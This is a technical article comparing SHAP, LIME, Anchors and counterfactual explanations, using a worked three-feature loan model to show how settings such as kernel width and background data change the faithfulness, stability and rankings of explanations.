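# Comparing SHAP, LIME, Anchors and counterfactual explanations on faithfulness, stability and resistance to manipulation

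## The four methods and the properties being compared

Explainable AI is research on explaining why a machine learning model produced a particular output. Much of it deals with black-box models, which people can query for outputs but whose inner workings they do not use, perhaps because the owner keeps them secret or because they would not help. Even small models are hard to describe from the inside. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three inputs, and it had 941 weights. SHAP, LIME, Anchors and counterfactual explanations do not use the model's inner workings. Each method changes the input, queries the model again and builds an explanation from the outputs. The methods are therefore model-agnostic, meaning that they apply to any model, and they produce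 local explanations, which explain one prediction rather than the model as a whole.

Explaining a single prediction can help with debugging. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a text classifier that distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. An explanation of one prediction revealed a problem that could not be seen from the accuracy figure. The prediction was based on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

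A person affected by a decision has a different use for an explanation. CDBF's commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* describes a case, decided in February 2025, in which a mobile operator refused an Austrian customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that whoever is responsible for such a decision must describe the procedure and principles actually applied. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also provides a right to an explanation in certain circumstances, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

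### What each method returns

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in that 2016 paper, returns a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the black-box model near one input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, queries the model on each, gives more weight to the copies that resemble the original, and fits a linear model with only a few non-zero weights. The altered copies and their weights make up the neighbourhood, and the choice of neighbourhood matters a good deal. The user sees the surrogate's weights. If a model predicts that a patient has flu, for instance, LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. The surrogate only has to match the model locally. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even there,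 no linear surrogate may match it, and they suggest measuring the fit and showing the figure to the user.

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) returns an attribution, a list of scores showing how much each feature contributed to the prediction. LIME's weights are also an attribution, but SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the actual prediction and a base value, the prediction expected when no feature values are known. SHAP divides this difference using the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory that dates from 1953. The rule adds features one at a time, measures how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) was a forerunner of SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).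 They proved that only one additive attribution meets three conditions: the scores add up, absent features get a score of zero, and a feature's score does not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The proof does not specify what it means for a feature to be absent. In practice, the values for absent features usually come from background data, a set of reference records that someone has to choose.

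An anchor is an if-then rule that is sufficient, or nearly sufficient, for the prediction. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) partly addresses a weakness in LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers. LIME's explanation of "This movie is not bad" gives "not" a positive weight, and a reader who applies that weight to a sentence containing "not good" will guess wrong. The anchor is the pair "not" and "bad", because when both are present the model predicts positive sentiment at least 95% of the time. That percentage is the rule's precision, the share of inputs satisfying the rule that receive the same prediction. Its coverage is the share of all inputs to which the rule applies. An earlier short paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), used both words for people's guesses about a model, with coverage meaning how often people think they can predict it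 and precision meaning how often they are right. Both of a rule's quantities depend on the altered inputs that the method samples, which can be off-distribution, meaning artificial and unlike anything in the real data. For example, to explain why a classifier labelled an image a beagle, Ribeiro and colleagues kept parts of the dog and laid another picture over everything else.

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input with a different outcome. Wachter and colleagues proposed it in 2017 with the example of a lender who refused an applicant earning £30,000 but would have agreed if the applicant had earned £45,000 and everything else had been the same. A counterfactual is valid if the proposed change alters the model's prediction, and ideally it is the smallest change that does. They proposed it for legal purposes, to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next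 time. The closest earlier work they found, by Martens and Provost, removed words from web pages until a classifier stopped labelling them "adult". One prediction usually has several valid counterfactuals, and each reveals only some of what the decision depends on. If the closest one changes the applicant's race, then race affected the decision, but if it leaves race unchanged, race may still have had an effect.

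### A loan model with eight cases

A toy loan model makes it possible to check explanations by hand. It has three yes/no features, 1 for yes and 0 for no: high income (I), low debt (D) and no late payments (L). The score is

score = 0.1 + 0.3·I + 0.5·D·L

and the lender approves the loan at 0.5 or more. Only eight kinds of applicant are possible.

| High income (I) | Low debt (D) | No late payments (L) | Score | Decision |
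|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | refused |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | refused |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | approved |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | refused |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | refused |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | approved |

Approval requires both D and L and depends on nothing else. Income moves every applicant's score by 0.3, either from 0.1 to 0.4 or from 0.6 to 0.9, without crossing 0.5. Paying down debt has no effect for an applicant with late payments.

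The applicant to be explained is in the last row, with I = D = L = 1 and a score of 0.9. With a low income, she would score 0.6 and still get the loan. With either high debt or late payments, she would score 0.4 and the lender would refuse her. An attribution of her score will therefore normally give income some credit, while an anchor for her approval can leave income out. Both answers are right, though they seem to disagree, because the score and the decision are different outputs. We can tell they are right because the table provides a ground truth, which is an explanation known to be correct from how the model was built. Models in ordinary use do not come with one.

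### Faithfulness, truth and plausibility

Faithfulness, which many papers call "fidelity", is how well an explanation reflects what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it more ambitiously, as how accurately the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, but a method that only queries the model cannot identify that process. Suppose one bank computes the loan score from the formula and another looks it up in the eight-row table. Both programs answer every query alike, so any of the four methods, run with the same settings, would explain them identically. For these methods, faithfulness has to mean agreement with the model's behaviour, meaning what it outputs and how the output changes when the inputs do.

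An explanation can be faithful to a model that is wrong about the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person more because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign correctly explains the belief but is no evidence of trustworthiness. Likewise, if the loan model approves people who later default, a faithful explanation of the approvals will contain the same mistake.

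Versions of a single method can differ in which of the two aims they serve. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. One version of SHAP gave body mass index no credit, since the model did not use it. Another version, which accounts for correlations between features in the data, gave it some credit because it correlates with features that the model did use. Chen and colleagues do not regard either result as an error. They favour the first version for loan applicants, who need to know why a particular model refused them. On peer-to-peer lending data, resetting the features that this version ranked highest to their average values cut the predicted risk of default much further than resetting those the second version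 ranked highest. The second version did better in a simulated search for the genes behind a drug response, where it recovered more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that they had used to generate the response.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to the people who read it. "Approved because of her high income" would convince most readers, but it is false of the toy model's decision. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, will take the explanation for the model's reasoning. They argue that human ratings cannot catch this, because raters who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation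 when it is wrong. People would do better at their task by trusting the model when the highlights look sensible, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The argument seems sound, but it applies only to using people to test faithfulness, and it is still worth asking whether explanations help people.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. It is less clear how to measure that degree. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

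### Three kinds of stability

Run-to-run stability is how little an explanation changes when someone reruns the same method on the same input and model. LIME draws its altered copies of the input at random, so a second run can give different weights. In *Inpainting Insights* (2026), LIME was run ten times on each of 100 images, and its rankings of the most important image regions had an average agreement of 0.889, where 1 is complete agreement. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) attributes LIME's poorer results on process data to the same random sampling.

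Input stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If the model treats two applicants who earn $50,000 and $51,000 alike, their explanations should be much the same. The definitions collected in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) suggest that many authors use "stability" in this sense.

Stability under retraining is how well an explanation still holds for a new version of the model. For example, a rejected loan applicant may learn from a counterfactual that she would have been approved with more savings. If the bank refits its model on newer data during the two years she spends saving, the extra savings may no longer be enough.

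*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions of these properties and found that different papers call the same property robustness, stability or even fidelity. It is safer to identify a score by what the researchers varied (the random seed, the input or the model) than by its name.

People rely on the stability of explanations without noticing. Günther and colleagues describe a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who learns that she would get a loan if she had $14,000. She is likely to assume that a larger balance would also work, that the advice will still hold when she turns 34, and that applicants much like her would get similar advice. The definition of a counterfactual guarantees none of this. They give an example of a random forest, a common type of model for tabular data, in which a formally correct counterfactual fails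 if the person goes further in the recommended direction.

A perfectly stable explanation can still be wrong. A program that answers "high income" for every applicant, on every run and for every version of the model, is wrong about all eight decisions on the toy model. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) tested a constant explainer of this sort. It scored a perfect 1 on the paper's measure of stability over time, but the features it ranked highest were useless for prediction, with an R² (the share of variation explained) of about zero. A method based on the model's gradients scored only 0.21 for stability, but its top features reached an R² of 0.87.

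Explanations should differ between similar inputs when the model treats those inputs differently. Two applicants in the toy model who differ only in their payment record can score 0.9 and 0.4, and identical explanations would hide the reason. The problem, which Subhash and colleagues also mention, is an explanation that changes faster than the model does. Repeated runs on the same input can also differ without error. Wachter and colleagues start their search from several random points and may find several different counterfactuals, which they would offer to the applicant as alternatives. SHAP scores, however, have one correct value once the model, the input and the treatment of absent features are fixed, so if two runs differ, at least one is wrong.

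Faithfulness and stability can be measured on the assumption that whoever runs the method wants a good explanation. Resistance to manipulation covers the case where they do not. A lender, for example, chooses the model, the background data and which of several valid counterfactuals to provide, and may want to hide some features. Günther and colleagues cite earlier research showing that an adversary can manipulate SHAP's output and can train a model so that its counterfactuals are unstable.

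## Computing a LIME or SHAP explanation

LIME and SHAP both compute their scores by making altered copies of an input, querying the model on each copy, and fitting a weighted linear formula to the outputs. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed that LIME and KernelSHAP, the usual model-agnostic way of estimating SHAP scores, use the same least-squares fit over different neighbourhoods. They also proved a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no explanation simpler than the model fits it well over every neighbourhood. The most important settings are therefore those that determine which copies a method makes and how much weight each copy gets.

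### LIME step by step

LIME starts by translating the input into a list of yes/no components. In a text, a component is a word, which can be present or absent. In an image, it is a patch of similar pixels, which LIME either leaves alone or greys out. In a table, it is a feature, which either keeps its original value (or range of values) or doesn't. This limits what LIME can find. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues note that no list of present and absent patches could explain a model that labels sepia-toned images "retro".

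LIME then makes each altered copy by switching off a random selection of components, and records the model's output for it, which for a classifier is the probability of the class in question. Ribeiro and colleagues write the remaining steps, weighting the copies by closeness and fitting the surrogate, as a single minimisation:

explanation(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black-box model and G is a set of surrogates that a person could read, such as linear models. L measures how badly g imitates f near the input x, and Ω measures how complicated g is. For linear surrogates they use

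L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over the altered copies. Each copy appears as z, the form that the model accepts, and as z′, its form in 1s and 0s. D is the distance from the original, π(z) is the copy's weight, and σ is the kernel width, which controls how fast the weight falls with distance. Ω limits the explanation to at most K non-zero weights. Finding the best K components exactly would take too long, so LIME chooses them with the lasso, a form of regression that drives small weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares. With 5,000 copies, explaining a prediction by a forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a 2016 laptop. Explaining a prediction by an image network took about ten minutes.

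### LIME's defaults for tables

Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, worked out what the standard Python implementation computes for continuous features. The implementation first divides each feature into four ranges at the quartiles of the training data, so that an explanation can refer to "income between £20,000 and £32,000". To make a copy, it picks a range at random for each feature and draws a value from a bell curve truncated to that range. A component is 1 if the copy's value falls in the same range as the original's. Because LIME picks the range for each feature separately, the copies lose the correlations between features, and many can be off-distribution.

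A copy that lands in a different range on k features gets the weight exp(−k/2ν²), where ν is the kernel width. (The extra 2 is only a different convention for measuring the width.) According to the LIME package's documentation, the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. At that width, a copy that matches the input on no feature still gets 41% of the weight of a copy that matches on every feature, so the default explanation is only loosely local. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) makes the related criticism that, because LIME discretises before it samples, the copies resemble the whole dataset more than the surroundings of one input, and only the weights make the explanation local.

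Garreau and von Luxburg show that, apart from sampling noise, LIME gives zero weight to a feature that the model does not use, and that if the model is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's coefficients. But all inputs whose feature values fall in the same ranges get the same explanation. The model's output usually varies within those ranges, so the surrogate cannot match it for all of them.

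Changing the number of ranges can also reduce a feature's weight to almost zero. For a linear model, LIME's weight for a feature is the model's coefficient times the difference between the feature's average value in the input's own range and its average over the other ranges. That difference can be zero if the input lies in a middle range. Garreau and von Luxburg explained a linear model with ten features, using training data spread evenly between −10 and 10. The weights were well away from zero with four ranges per feature but nearly zero with five, although the model and the input were the same.

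If a user switches discretisation off, the weights become slopes. LIME then draws its copies around the average of the training data by default, rather than around the input.

### Kernel width, samples and feature selection

In *LIME and Neighborhood*, Kopper simulated a target that rises and falls with one feature like a sine wave and trained a random forest on it. Kopper then used LIME to explain a point where the curve was falling. At a kernel width of 0.08, LIME estimated a slope of −4.5, which describes the curve well at that point. At a width of 2, the slope averaged 0.64, with the sign reversed because LIME was now fitting a line to the whole curve.

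When the kernel is very narrow, so few copies have any weight that the slopes vary widely from run to run. In another of Kopper's simulations, a feature had a slope of 5 up to a threshold and no effect beyond it, and LIME recovered the right slope only at widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. He advises using the narrowest width that gives stable coefficients. The surrogate's goodness of fit can't be used to find that width, because a surrogate can fit a tiny area almost perfectly.

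Garreau and von Luxburg also saw the signs of LIME's weights change with the kernel width, on a model of wine data. They still recommend wide kernels, because the weights all shrink to zero as the width does. The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to. Once LIME has discretised the data, a copy at the far end of the input's own quartile counts as a perfect match, however narrow the kernel is. Making the explanation more local therefore requires using more ranges or not discretising at all. In both analyses, the width hardly matters for a linear model unless the width is extremely small.

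By default, the package makes 5,000 copies for tables and 1,000 for images, and it reports at most ten features for a table. Making more copies reduces random variation between runs. If the user asks for six or fewer features, LIME adds them to the surrogate one at a time. Otherwise, it fits the surrogate with all the features and keeps those with the largest product of weight and value. A feature missing from the list may therefore still have affected the prediction. The package's fitting routine also returns the surrogate's R² and its prediction for the original input, and both are worth keeping.

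### LIME on the loan model

The toy loan model, with its score of 0.1 + 0.3·I + 0.5·D·L, is small enough to use every altered copy instead of a sample. The applicant has a high income (I), low debt (D) and no late payments (L), so switching a feature off can mean changing its 1 to a 0. That produces all eight kinds of applicant. If they have equal weights, the best linear surrogate is

−0.025 + 0.30·I + 0.25·D + 0.25·L

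Income gets a weight of 0.30 because it always adds 0.3 to the score. Low debt (D) adds 0.5 for the half of the applicants who have no late payments (L) and nothing for the other half, so its weight is the average, 0.25. L gets 0.25 for the same reason. The fit has an R² of 0.775. The surrogate is off by 0.125 for all eight applicants, too low when D and L are the same and too high when they differ, because a linear formula can't represent an effect that requires both. It gives our applicant about 0.78 instead of 0.9.

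Now suppose each switched-off feature multiplies a copy's weight by w. Copies with no late payments then carry a share 1/(1+w) of the total weight, so D's coefficient becomes 0.5/(1+w), as does L's. Income's coefficient stays at 0.30. All three are equal at w = 2/3, and D's and L's are larger than income's when w is below that. As w approaches zero, D's and L's coefficients approach 0.5, the amount the applicant would lose if only D or only L changed.

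With three features, LIME's default width corresponds to w ≈ 0.74. D and L then get 0.287, and income ranks first. If the user lowers the multiplier in the default width from 0.75 to 0.6, D and L get 0.307, and income ranks last. The user cannot determine from the data or the model which multiplier to prefer.

### The Shapley value

SHAP treats a prediction as a sum to be shared out. In cooperative game theory, v(S) is what a group of players S can earn on their own. For SHAP the players are the features, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. With M features, the Shapley value of feature i is

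φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the loan model, if absent features are set to 0, low debt adds 0.5 when L comes before it and nothing otherwise. L comes before low debt in three of the six orders, so low debt's Shapley value is 0.25.

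Game theorists usually justify this rule by showing that it is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(all features) − v(no features), so a score of 0.25 accounts for exactly 0.25 of the prediction. Symmetry requires two features to get equal scores if they add the same amount to every set, as D and L do. The null-player axiom requires a feature that never changes v to get a score of zero. Additivity requires that if a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs, so one can explain a forest by explaining each tree and averaging the scores. Lundberg and Lee proved that their three conditions lead to the same scores.

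They also tested whether people divide credit this way. In one story, three men won $1 for each question their best scorer answered correctly. The men got five, four and zero right, so they won $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0, because either of the first two men could have earned $4 alone, so they split that, and the first man gets the remaining dollar. In this story and another about a sickness score, participants' answers were much closer to SHAP than to the other methods tested. Participants knew the rules of these games, which raters of real explanations usually don't, so the result is good evidence that the division seems fair. But it isn't evidence that v was chosen well, and the axioms don't help with that choice.

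### How KernelSHAP recovers it by regression

Using the formula directly requires v for every set of features. That is 4,096 sets with 12 features and more than a billion with 30. KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the sets instead, as LIME does, but with no complexity penalty and with the weight

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) · |z′| · (M − |z′|) ]

where |z′| is the number of features present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of sets of that size. Lundberg and Lee proved that when the regression covers all the sets, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which forces the surrogate to match the base value and the prediction exactly. Among the other sets, those with almost no features or almost all of them count most. With 12 features, a set of one or eleven has 252 times the weight of a set of six. LIME's kernel is lopsided by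 comparison, since it favours only copies with most features still present.

With three features, all six intermediate sets have the same weight, 1/3. On the loan model with absent features set to 0, the base value is 0.1 and the scores must add up to 0.8. The regression gives scores of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.25, the same as LIME with equal weights, but its errors fall on different cases from LIME's. KernelSHAP matches the applicant and the all-zero case exactly and is too high by 0.25 in four of the six cases between them, so scores can add up correctly even when the formula fits the intermediate cases badly. The two methods' scores generally differ too. Lundberg and Lee found that LIME's values could be far from SHAP's on two decision trees, one using all ten of its input features and the other only 3 of 100.

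When there are too many sets to try, KernelSHAP samples them, which introduces random error. By default, the SHAP package takes 2,048 samples plus two for every feature. It also keeps only ten features by default, a rule that replaced an automatic one in version 0.47, so a zero may mean that the feature was dropped. Patel (2026) switched this selection off for a 12-feature model in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, because false zeros create ties in the ranking and the scores may no longer add up. Small problems need neither sampling nor selection. According to R Documentation's *Kernel SHAP*, the R package kernelshap computes exact values for up to eight features, relative to the chosen background data.

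### Background data

KernelSHAP simulates a feature's absence by replacing its value with values from the background data and averaging the model's outputs. The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set as background data for small problems, and a single reference record or a summary for larger ones. RDocumentation recommends up to 500 training rows, or a single row where the data have a natural "off" value, such as a blank pixel in an image of a handwritten digit. The main reason to use fewer rows is to reduce computation. Patel used 1,500 feature sets and 40 background rows, so each explanation required 60,000 model inputs and took about 2.5 seconds.

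The background determines what SHAP compares the prediction with. For the loan model, SHAP explains why the applicant scored 0.9 rather than 0.1 if the background is an all-zero reference, or rather than the average of 0.375 if it is all eight kinds of applicant. Half of those eight have a high income, so income's attribution halves to 0.15. Only a quarter have both low debt and no late payments, so those two features keep three quarters of their combined 0.5. That leaves 0.375, or 0.1875 each.

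| Method and settings | I | D | L | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, absent features set to 0, equal weights | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | income |
| LIME, same but with w = 1/2 | 0.30 | 0.333 | 0.333 | debt and payments |
| SHAP, all-zero reference | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | income |
| SHAP, all eight cases as background | 0.15 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | debt and payments |

Changing the settings alone can therefore reverse a ranking. All four rows use the same model, applicant and output, and none of the calculations involves random sampling or contains an error. A lender who wanted to emphasise income could choose the settings from a row that gives it more weight.

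Linear models show the same dependence in a simple formula. If the features are independent, the SHAP score of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − average of xᵢ), where wᵢ is the model's coefficient. A person with an average income gets a score of zero for income however heavily the model relies on it. (Lundberg and Lee print the model's intercept as the base value here, but the scores add up only if the base value is the average prediction.)

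Summarising the background saves time but can also change the scores. *k*-means, a common method, replaces groups of similar records with their averages. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that this defines a different background and therefore different scores, whereas a random sample of rows estimates the scores for the full training data. Averaging can also produce impossible records. Patel's data stored occupations as whole-number codes, and the model would have treated an average of two codes as a person with no occupation, so Patel used real rows. According to *RelShap* (2026), using the training data or the full dataset as the background makes a negligible difference if their distributions match, but a heavily skewed background can distort the scores substantially.

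### Marginal and conditional SHAP

Suppose SHAP is given an applicant's income but not her debt. Marginal SHAP, also called interventional, draws absent features independently of the known ones, so it would draw her debt from all the background records. Conditional SHAP, also called observational, takes the known features into account, so it would draw her debt only from the records of people with a similar income. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP conditionally, then assumed that features are independent to make it easier to compute, which in practice gives the marginal version.

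The loan model's decision, 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, depends on D and L but not on income. Suppose that half of the lender's past applicants had both high income and low debt, the other half had neither, and half of each group had no late payments. A quarter of all applicants were therefore approved, so the scores for our approved applicant must add up to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

| Version | I | D | L |
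|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Conditional | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.417 |

Conditional SHAP gives income as much credit as debt, since in these records either one reveals the other. The null-player axiom still holds, because learning the applicant's income changes the expected decision. But conditional SHAP violates a stricter requirement, that a feature the model ignores should get zero credit. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work that proposed this requirement as an axiom called Dummy. Marginal SHAP meets it, but does so by querying the model about applicants with both high income and high debt, a combination this lender has never seen.

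Researchers disagree about which version to use. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for computing conditional values, argues that marginal values are misleading when features are highly dependent, partly because the model's output for implausible combinations of feature values has little practical relevance. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) attributes the disagreement to the assumptions each version makes in place of missing causal information and concludes that the conditional version is "fundamentally unsound from a causal perspective". Chen and colleagues, whose lending and gene examples favoured different versions, think the choice depends on the application, though they expect the marginal version to suit most attempts to explain a model.

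The marginal version seems the better default for judging faithfulness, because it measures what the model does when its inputs change. The objection about implausible inputs is still serious, because a model can behave oddly on data unlike its training data, and that behaviour affects the average. Conditional SHAP is better suited to studying what information the predictions carry. Chen and colleagues suggest using it to detect whether a model relies on proxies for a sensitive feature that its developers left out, although they add that a simple correlation analysis could also find them.

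Conditional scores are also harder to compute, because they require an estimate of how the features depend on each other. Chen and colleagues list methods for this that include bell-curve models, similarity-weighted samples and neural networks, each with its own assumptions. They simulated a linear model with coefficients 1, 2 and 3 and an input of 1 on each feature. Independent features got scores of exactly 1, 2 and 3, while correlation split the credit between features and made the estimates converge more slowly. If the last two features were perfectly correlated, they would get 2.5 each. The scores also depend on which features the explanation includes. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the explanation of their mortality model, which did not use it, the scores of the features that the model did use fell.

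### TreeSHAP and other exact variants

TreeSHAP computes SHAP scores for decision trees and for models made of many trees. It reads the trees' splits instead of sampling sets of features, so it is fast and avoids the error that sampling them would introduce. It is not model-agnostic, because it needs access to the trees. Its scores are exact for a given treatment of absent features, and it offers two such treatments. The interventional mode computes marginal scores from a background dataset. SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows for this dataset, and running time is proportional to the number of rows. The path-dependent mode needs no background dataset, because it uses the number of training records that went down each branch.

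The two modes can give different scores, and users may not notice which one they are running. Since version 0.47, the SHAP package has used the interventional mode if the user supplies a background and the path-dependent mode otherwise. shapiq, another Python library, defaults to the path-dependent mode. The units of the scores also depend on the model. For an XGBoost classifier, TreeSHAP's scores add up to log-odds by default, whereas for a scikit-learn random forest they add up to a probability.

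Interventional scores can be computed by explaining the prediction against each background row separately and averaging the results. For the loan model's eight cases, this again gives 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1875. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) uses this to save time. Many background rows take the same turns on the way to a given leaf, so its algorithm counts how often each pattern of turns occurs and handles each pattern once.

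TreeSHAP can also separate a feature's own effect from its interactions. In the loan model, which can be written as a tree, this reveals an interaction that LIME and ordinary SHAP scores do not show. With an all-zero reference, income has its own effect of 0.30, while low debt and no late payments have none. Their combined contribution of 0.5 comes entirely from their interaction, and ordinary SHAP scores split it into 0.25 each.

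### What to record

A reader needs to know the settings to interpret or reproduce a set of scores. These are the main settings for tabular data, with their defaults in the LIME and SHAP Python packages.

| Setting | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Output explained | class probability or predicted value | the function's output, untransformed |
| Source of replacement values | training-data statistics, in quartile ranges | background data supplied by the user |
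| Weights | exponential kernel, width 0.75 × √columns | Shapley kernel |
| Number of samples | 5,000 | 2,048 + 2 × features |
| Features kept | 10 | 10 |
| Random seed | not fixed | not fixed |

The record should also include the model version, the software version (because defaults change), and the exact input and how its features were encoded. For SHAP, it should specify the algorithm and whether the scores are marginal or conditional, and include the actual background rows, because a description such as "a sample of the training data" is not enough to repeat the calculation. For LIME, it should include the distance measure, the feature selection method and the surrogate's R².

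Patel's study is a good example of how to report these settings. Besides the KernelSHAP settings already mentioned, it reports that each explanation was repeated three times with KernelSHAP and five times with LIME, all with reproducible seeds. Patel ran LIME with 5,000 copies and all 12 features, and switched off discretisation because the experiment was about the effect of discretising age, which LIME would otherwise have done itself. The study also states that the SHAP scores were in probability, while each LIME coefficient for a continuous feature was a slope per standard deviation. Patel therefore converted each score to a share of its explanation's total before comparing the sizes of the two.

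## Computing an anchor or a counterfactual

LIME and SHAP divide a model's output among the features, whereas an anchor usually gives conditions that are enough to keep the model's decision, and a counterfactual usually gives changes that would reverse it. Anchors and counterfactuals are both found by search, so the result depends on which changes the search considers, how it scores them and when it stops.

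### Rules, precision and coverage

An anchor consists of one or more conditions, all of which the input meets. Ribeiro and colleagues used anchors to explain a model that predicted which loans on the Lending Club website would turn out badly. For one loan, the anchor for a "bad" prediction was a FICO credit score of 649 or less. For another, the anchor for a "good" prediction was a score between 649 and 699 and a loan of $5,400 to $10,000.

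To assess a rule A, the method draws altered inputs z from a sampling distribution and compares the model's predictions for them with its prediction for the original input x. Precision and coverage are both probabilities:

precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A )

coverage(A) = P( z satisfies A )

A rule that fixes every feature at its exact value has perfect precision but applies to almost nobody else. The task is therefore to find the widest rule that is precise enough:

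maximise coverage(A), subject to P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

The threshold τ is usually 0.95. The method can only estimate precision from samples, so δ sets the acceptable risk that a rule's true precision is below τ.

We can simply count cases for the toy loan model's approved applicant, who has all three advantages, if we assume that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
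|---|---|---|
| no conditions | 1 | 1/4 |
| high income | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| low debt | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| no late payments | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| high income and low debt | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| high income and no late payments | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| low debt and no late payments | 1/4 | 1 |
| all three | 1/8 | 1 |

The anchor is "low debt and no late payments", the widest rule with a precision of at least 0.95. Adding income to a rule never raises its precision, because the decision doesn't depend on income.

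### How the search spends its queries

With 12 features there are 4,096 possible rules, and estimating the precision of each one takes many queries. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore build the rule one condition at a time. The search starts with an empty rule, tries adding each remaining condition, keeps the most precise result, and repeats until a rule passes the threshold. For our applicant, the first round compares "high income" (precision 1/4), "low debt" (1/2) and "no late payments" (1/2). If the search picks "low debt", adding "high income" leaves the precision at 1/2, but adding "no late payments" raises it to 1, and the search stops.

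Sampling every candidate rule equally would waste queries on the bad ones. Choosing between candidates is a bandit problem, like that of a gambler trying to find the slot machine that pays best in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and a pull means drawing an altered input that satisfies the rule, querying the model, and recording whether the prediction stayed the same.

The KL-LUCB algorithm chooses which candidate rules to sample. It keeps an upper and a lower confidence bound on each rule's precision. At each step it samples from only two rules: the one with the highest estimated precision, and whichever other rule has the highest upper bound. It stops when the second rule's upper bound is no more than a tolerance ε above the first rule's lower bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the first rule's precision is then within ε of the best candidate's. If it is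 still unclear whether that rule passes the threshold τ, the method keeps sampling from it until the bounds are tight enough to tell. The tolerance is necessary because two rules can be equally precise, as low debt and no late payments are in the loan example, and no amount of sampling could then show that one is better.

A search that keeps only one rule can't undo a bad early choice, and it returns the first precise rule it finds, which may not be the widest. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use beam search, which keeps the B best candidates in each round, and return the anchor with the highest coverage. Adding a condition can never increase coverage, so the search can drop any candidate that covers less than the best anchor so far. They used B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and left studying the effect of these settings to future work. According to *A Sea of Words* (2022), the default implementation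 minimises the number of conditions instead of maximising coverage, which can take a lot of computation. Shorter rules tend to cover more, but a rule with two common conditions can cover more people than a rule with one rare condition.

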